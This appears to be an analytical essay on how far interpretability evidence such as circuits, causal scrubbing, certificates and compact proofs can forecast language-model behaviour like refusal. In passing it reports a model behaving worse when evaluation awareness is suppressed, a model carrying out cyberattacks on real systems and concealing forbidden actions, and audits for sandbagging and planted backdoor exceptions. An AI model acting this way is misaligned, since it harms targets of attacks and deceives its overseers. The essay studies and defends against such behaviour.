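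Their main reason is that researchers can easily fool themselves about progress. The team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately and how sparsely they reconstructed activations, but it was never clear how much a better score mattered. They learned more from practical tasks. For instance, they had predicted that a probe built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar inputs, but it mostly did not.

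This need not contradict Huang and colleagues' results, because the two sets of features were chosen differently. An autoencoder supplies features that people can interpret, whereas Huang and colleagues selected features that the model used to do the task. If a feature is easy to interpret but plays no part in producing the answer, there is no particular reason to expect it to predict the answer on new inputs.

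The team takes Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness as its example. In that work, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, but it rose to about 8% when the researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness. They learned that the 0% was misleading without a full account of the model.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* allows that more ambitious work could succeed with time, but some readers think the team behind it gave up too early. One commenter doubts that anyone can plan a major discovery by asking how it will be useful within ten years, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that if every method has to beat simple tests of a model's outputs, the surviving methods will be those that score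 well, whether or not they produced any understanding. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the team's change of approach but objects that the team never explains how researchers would notice that a stand-in task had stopped tracking the real goal.

That objection matters for prediction because a method that predicts well on today's stand-in task may fail on a later model, and understanding why the method works might be the only way to foresee that failure. But the ambitious programme has not yet produced that understanding for a whole language model, and formal proofs about behaviour have so far been limited to small models.

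Anthropic, long the main home of the ambitious programme, described a similar shift on 3 December 2026. Its interpretability team had aimed to decompose models fully into interpretable parts, but now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading its chain of thought may reveal less. Anthropic also has incidents to explain, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to conceal forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what was going on inside the model when it acted, and they can get leads from tools such as the autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used in audits.

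These are mostly questions about what a model has already done, and partial knowledge is often enough to answer them. Lindsey does keep one predictive aim for the team, which is to anticipate how training will shape the alignment of future models. That will require mechanisms whose effects carry over from one model to the next.

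## What further evidence would close the gap?

To get from a circuit to a forecast, a researcher has to establish a chain of separate premises, and most studies test only the first few. Some kind of test exists for each of the others:

| What has to be true | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The circuit reproduces the behaviour on the tested inputs | Sufficiency, scored prompt by prompt and including the model's errors |
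| The model really uses the circuit | Necessity, comparison with random circuits, causal scrubbing |
| The labels on the circuit's parts are right | Causal scrubbing, and predictions that people make from the explanation |
| The circuit also runs on untested inputs | Predictions fixed in advance, a search for disagreements and, in small models, proofs |
| No other mechanism produces or overrides the behaviour | Behavioural tests, and audits by methods that have worked on known cases |
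| Later training changes none of this | The same tests, repeated on each new version |

### Five things to measure

Barez and colleagues propose judging interpretability claims on five dimensions, and want researchers to report all of them, not just the favourable ones:

- Attribution faithfulness: do a method's importance scores match the effects of actually altering the components?
- Completeness: how much of the behaviour do the components account for?
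- Stability: does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new random seed or a paraphrased prompt?
- Causal validity: are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to this behaviour?
- Human interpretability: does the explanation help people to predict or repair the model?

Four of their formulas bear most directly on prediction. Here C is the circuit, G is the full model and m is the behaviour's average score:

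necessity = 1 − m(G without C) / m(G)

sufficiency = m(C alone) / m(G)

specificity = |effect of ablating C on the target behaviour| / sum of |effects| on the target and control behaviours

explanation utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

Suppose a model's refusal score averages 0.90 on a set of dangerous requests, 0.18 with the circuit ablated and 0.63 with only the circuit running. Necessity is 1 − 0.18/0.90 = 0.80, and sufficiency is 0.63/0.90 = 0.70. This would be a fairly ordinary result, since according to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour and is seldom small, necessary and sufficient at once.

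A necessity of 0.80 doesn't show whether the model would still produce the behaviour by another route on other prompts. It also doesn't show that the circuit needs all its parts, and neither does removing them one at a time. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy example in which one component outputs the right answer and two others output the same irrelevant bit. The two copies of that bit cancel out when the circuit combines the outputs. Removing only one of those two components breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves it working perfectly.

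A sufficiency test runs the circuit with the rest of the model disabled, so it can't reveal a component elsewhere that overrides the circuit.

Specificity depends on which other behaviours the researchers check. If ablating the circuit lowers the refusal score by 0.72 and a moral judgement score by 0.24, specificity is 0.72/0.96 = 0.75. If they had checked arithmetic instead, and its score had changed by 0.01, specificity would have been 0.72/0.73, or about 0.99.

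Explanation utility comes closest to measuring whether people can use an explanation to forecast what a model will do. People read the explanation and predict the model's responses to held-out prompts, and the researcher compares their accuracy with that of people who had no explanation. If accuracy is 85% with the explanation and 80% without it, the utility is 0.05. The measure covers only the kinds of prompt in the test, and people may predict well from a false explanation that happens to fit those prompts.

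Some of the framework's other measures reveal problems that averages hide. Behavioural coverage is the share of prompts on which ablating the circuit changes the score by at least a chosen amount, including prompts on which the model does better without the circuit. Paraphrase consistency is 1 if ablation has the same effect for every wording of a request. Effects of 1 and 3 on two versions of a request give 0.8, and effects of 2 and −2 give 0.

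Barez and colleagues call the framework a starting point. They accept that its thresholds may be arbitrary, that a full evaluation may take too many resources in large studies, and that a method can do well on one task and badly on another. Even with better thresholds, the framework would be limited as a forecasting tool, because every formula defines the behaviour as a set of prompts that the researchers chose. Perfect scores on all five dimensions would still describe only prompts of those kinds.

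### Predictions fixed in advance

To find out whether an account extends to new kinds of input, researchers can commit themselves before they look at the results:

1. List the new kinds of input, described so that anyone could recognise them without running the model.
2. Write down what the circuit implies for each kind, including at least one on which it implies that the model will fail.
3. Choose a simpler forecast to beat, such as the guess of someone who has read only the prompt.
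4. Run the model, and report the result for each kind of input separately.

Someone who sees the results first can often adjust a threshold or add a few edges until the circuit fits them. Huang and colleagues' tests on altered prompts shared much of this design, although they scored each answer after the model produced it.

The most useful test inputs are those for which rival accounts of a circuit predict different responses. If a refusal circuit might respond either to harm or just to alarming words, useful inputs would include mildly worded dangerous requests and harmless requests that sound alarming. Even a large test set of bluntly worded dangerous requests can't separate these accounts, because both predict that the circuit will respond.

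### What a clean record shows

Suppose that a model fails on a share p of inputs. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, is the value that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time. For 3,000 tests:

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.001

If the model never fails in 3,000 trials, we can put its failure rate below about 0.1%, because the upper limit after n trials without a failure is roughly 3/n when n is large. That still allows up to about 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

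The limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Three thousand refusals of ordinary English requests put no limit on failures in other languages, or on failures that users cause by searching for a prompt that works.

The trials must also be independent. If all 3,000 prompts come from 15 templates, and the model behaves the same way on every prompt from a given template, there are only 15 independent trials. The limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or about 18%.

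### Looking for disagreements

Researchers can look for inputs on which the circuit and the model differ most, most simply by running both on many prompts and examining the worst cases. The method of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso includes a formula for how many samples this takes. For example, the difference at the 99.5th percentile of 1,049 independent samples is an upper limit on the true 99th percentile, with 95% confidence.

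A limit on a percentile does not limit the values above it. For the name circuit in GPT-2 Small, the divergence between circuit and model was 9.25 at the 99th percentile and 12.25 at the 99.99th, but the highest value was 14.64.

The worst cases also need interpretation. For the circuit that picks a later year, the worst cases combined prompts that had a late starting year, such as 94, with replacement activations from prompts that had a very early one. These combinations change the range of valid answers most, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso note that anyone could have predicted they would be the worst. For a circuit that completes Python documentation, seven of the ten worst cases took their replacement activations from the same prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit then predicted "file" for code that didn't contain it. This suggests that components outside the circuit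 matter on some inputs.

Such a search can find only what the dataset contains. The sentences about two people used eight objects, so the search could not show what would happen if Mary planned to give someone an atomic bomb, a question uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso raise.

Researchers can also reword a prompt and check whether the same features stay active. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this by replacing words with synonyms and comparing the 20 most active features before and after. In a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2, changing a single word could reduce the overlap between the two sets to 0.37, averaged over layers, where 1 means identical sets. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to 0.13. In one example, a small change in wording made the features for a sentence about growing a pathogen culture suggest workplace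 culture instead, so an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction on 21% of the single-word replacements, so a change in the features does not always indicate a fault in the interpretation. The check has to compare the features with what the model does on the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues similarly treat reproducing a model's exact errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit.

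### Causal scrubbing

Ordinary ablation tests which parts matter. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) also tests what those parts are supposed to compute. Take a network that receives three numbers. The researcher's hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D answers yes if either check succeeds. Part C and the third number are irrelevant. The test goes as follows:

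1. Choose a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. Starting from the output and working backwards, replace the activation of each labelled part with its activation on a random input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. For part A, (8, 0, 4) would do, because its first number is also above 3.
3. Replace everything that the hypothesis calls irrelevant with activations from random inputs.
4. Repeat this for many reference inputs and measure how well the model still performs.

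If the hypothesis is right, none of these replacements should matter. The usual score uses the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error:

share recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_random is the loss with the correct answers shuffled. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* warns that the score can be negative or exceed 100% and means little as a fraction, so it is mainly useful for comparing hypotheses.

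Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. Its explanation had three parts, one about which heads matter and two about how those heads get their information. Testing the first part with one of the other two recovered 88% or 84% of performance, depending on which was used. Testing all three together recovered 72%, so the explanation was roughly right but wrong or incomplete in some details. For a two-layer model that continues repeated text, a simple version of the standard explanation recovered only 35%. Allowing information to flow through several more paths raised this to 86%.

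A higher score can also come from a weaker claim. A hypothesis that treats no two inputs as equivalent permits no real replacements, so it would score 100% without explaining anything. Researchers therefore have to report how specific their hypothesis is.

The method also cannot distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the dataset. If every dangerous request contains an alarming word, a detector of alarming words will look like a detector of danger. If a hypothesis leaves out parts of the model that work against the behaviour, replacing their activations may improve the score and make an incomplete account look complete.

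### Testing the method on known cases

Blind audits of model organisms, like the one for sandbagging, can measure how often a method is wrong. For refusal, researchers could plant a hidden exception in some copies of a model, such as complying with dangerous requests that mention a certain date. They would then count how many exceptions the method missed and how many unaltered copies it wrongly flagged.

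The innocent copies matter as much as the others, but studies tend to have few of them. Shone and Dunlap's audit had only 10. A method that flagged none of 10 innocent copies could still have a false alarm rate as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/10)).

Transformers compiled with Tracr serve the same purpose for circuit discovery. In both cases, the known answer comes from an artificial model. A behaviour instilled by deliberate training may leave clearer traces than one that develops by itself, and a compiled transformer is much tidier than a trained one. Failure on such models is a good reason to distrust a method, but success is weaker evidence that it will work on other models.

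### Certificates

The certified circuits of Anani and colleagues come with a guarantee that the search for a circuit is stable under limited changes to the discovery inputs. In their main image experiments, the guarantee covers a change to only one input, although with larger datasets it covered up to 59.

The certificate covers which components would stay in the circuit, not whether the circuit predicts the model's answers. On a set of photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers, the full model recognised 7% and the certified circuits 94%. Anani and colleagues made a separate circuit for each class and tested it on images of that class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100% on the crocodile images. The circuits' high accuracy may be useful in itself, but using them to forecast the model's answers would give the wrong forecast for at least 87% of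 the photographs.

Hadad and colleagues use a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output, to certify that a circuit agrees with its model. They connect both to the same input, and the verifier tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount anywhere in a region around each example. Circuits they found by ordinary sampling met this standard only 9.5% to 46.5% of the time, depending on the dataset. Circuits they found with the verifier always met it and were only somewhat larger.

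The computation was slow even for small image classifiers. On one dataset of small colour images, finding a circuit took about 50 minutes on average, compared with a quarter of a second for sampling. The regions also contain only slightly altered versions of known images, so the guarantee does not extend to new kinds of image.

For language models, Ladner and Althoff proved upper bounds on how far a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can depart from the computation it replaces when someone swaps in synonyms. They had to work one layer at a time because verifiers do not yet scale to the whole model. In GPT-2, the bounds were larger in later layers, arguably to the point where the features could no longer be meaningfully interpreted. Retraining the autoencoder for one middle layer reduced its bound by about 90%. Even then, they could guarantee that a feature would stay in the top 20 for only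 two or three of the 20 most active features.

### Proofs of performance

A proof can cover every possible input if the model is small enough. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy. They attended more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copied whatever they attended to.

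One way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Understanding the mechanism allows a shorter proof. The researcher keeps the parts of the model that the account explains and assumes the worst possible values for everything else. If an input still gets the right answer under that assumption, the actual model must get it right too. The researcher can then group inputs that the mechanism handles the same way and check only the worst case in each group.

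| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Analyse the model's separate paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the full account of the mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, and only the guarantee changes. More faithful explanations gave better guarantees for proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade an explanation's accuracy and simplicity.

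Two obstacles have confined such proofs to small models. The first is that researchers have written them by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main bottleneck for larger models. Automation might help with that. The second is that small errors compound, and each extra layer can make them larger. When Gross and colleagues slightly simplified each of several matrices and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the total was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice.

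Safety claims are also difficult to prove because a proof needs an exact definition of success. "The largest of four numbers" is exact, but nobody has a comparable definition of a dangerous request. These proofs also guarantee only average accuracy, so if a model is proven to be right on 95.3% of inputs, the inputs that matter most could still be in the remaining 4.7%.

### One claim, rewritten

Finding a refusal circuit in a model falls well short of showing that the model will refuse dangerous requests. The table applies the tests that are practical for a chat model to a hypothetical one, and each row shows what the new evidence adds.

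| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the circuit by patching, on 1,000 single-message requests in English | Altering these components changes the refusal score on these requests |
| Necessity is 0.80 and sufficiency 0.70 on held-out requests from the same source | The circuit accounts for most of the average refusal score on such requests, under this kind of ablation |
| Scrubbing recovers 75% when it swaps activations between requests that match in harm but not in wording | The circuit responds mainly to something that goes with harm, and not just to alarming words |
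| Predictions fixed in advance succeed for mild wording and for French, but fail when a request is spread over several messages | The account extends to mild wording and French, but not to longer conversations |
| A search finds that circuit and model disagree mostly on requests framed as fiction | The account doesn't cover fiction |
| The model refuses 3,000 out of 3,000 dangerous requests, sampled independently from single messages in English and French | The model fails to refuse fewer than about 0.1% of requests drawn this way, at 95% confidence |
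| An audit method that caught 15 of 20 planted exceptions finds none in this model | A hidden exception is less likely than before |

A claim that kept to this evidence would be something like this:

> Version 1 of the model refused all 3,000 dangerous requests in an independent sample of single messages in English and French. At 95% confidence, its failure rate on requests drawn this way is below about 0.1%. A circuit that responds to something associated with harm accounts for most of the refusal score on these requests, but not in fiction or longer conversations. An audit found no hidden exceptions, though it misses about a quarter of the exceptions planted to test it. Nobody has measured how the model responds to users who try to get around its refusals.

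Of this evidence, only the results of running the model put an upper limit on how often it will fail. The circuit helps researchers choose what to test next, including requests they would have had no reason to single out from behaviour alone. Suppose the circuit is barely active on 1% of dangerous requests. A random sample of 3,000 dangerous requests will include about 30 of these, and if the model refuses all 30, researchers can conclude only that its failure rate in that group is below about 10%. If they instead draw 3,000 requests from that group alone and the model refuses them all, the limit for the group falls to 0.1%.

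After further training, all of this evidence is about an earlier model. Barez and colleagues include agreement between training checkpoints in their stability dimension, and a developer can rerun the same mechanistic and behavioural tests on each new version. The results of one kind of test can change while the other's stay the same. If version 2 still refuses everything in the sample but the old circuit's sufficiency has fallen from 0.70 to 0.30, something else now produces many of the refusals. The new behavioural result is still valid, but the findings about mild wording, French and fiction need new tests because they rested partly on the old mechanism.

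### Is the standard too high?

A sceptic could object that no chat model will ever meet this standard, and one of the developers of causal scrubbing came to a similar view. In a later comment on Redwood Research's post, the developer doubts that interpretability will produce very faithful explanations of anything but toy models, and thinks nobody has produced any so far. The team gave up interpretability a few months after publishing the method, partly because of its own results. The developer now advises researchers who use a model's internals to measure whether their techniques work on practical tasks rather than how faithful their explanations are. Another commenter replied that the method had confirmed some accounts of toy models, including one of modular arithmetic.

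The objection is persuasive against trying to certify a chat model by explaining it completely, but less so against using incomplete evidence. Redwood Research itself compared interpretability to defeasible reasoning, in which people accept an argument while knowing that a later one may overturn it.

The audit of the invented model shows how much an imperfect test can contribute. Suppose that the developer began with a 10% suspicion of a hidden exception, and that the method misses 25% of exceptions and accuses 5% of innocent models. When it finds nothing, the chance of an exception falls to

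(0.10 × 0.25) / (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 2.8%

If natural exceptions are only half as easy to find as planted ones, the answer is about 7%, which is still better than 10%.

A second audit with the same error rates would lower the 2.8% to about 0.8% if its errors were independent of the first one's. If it used the same prompts and missed the same exceptions, the figure would stay at 2.8%, however careful the team was. Researchers who can run only a few tests should therefore choose tests likely to fail for different reasons, such as a behavioural trial on real requests, an examination of the weights and an attempt by outsiders to break the model.
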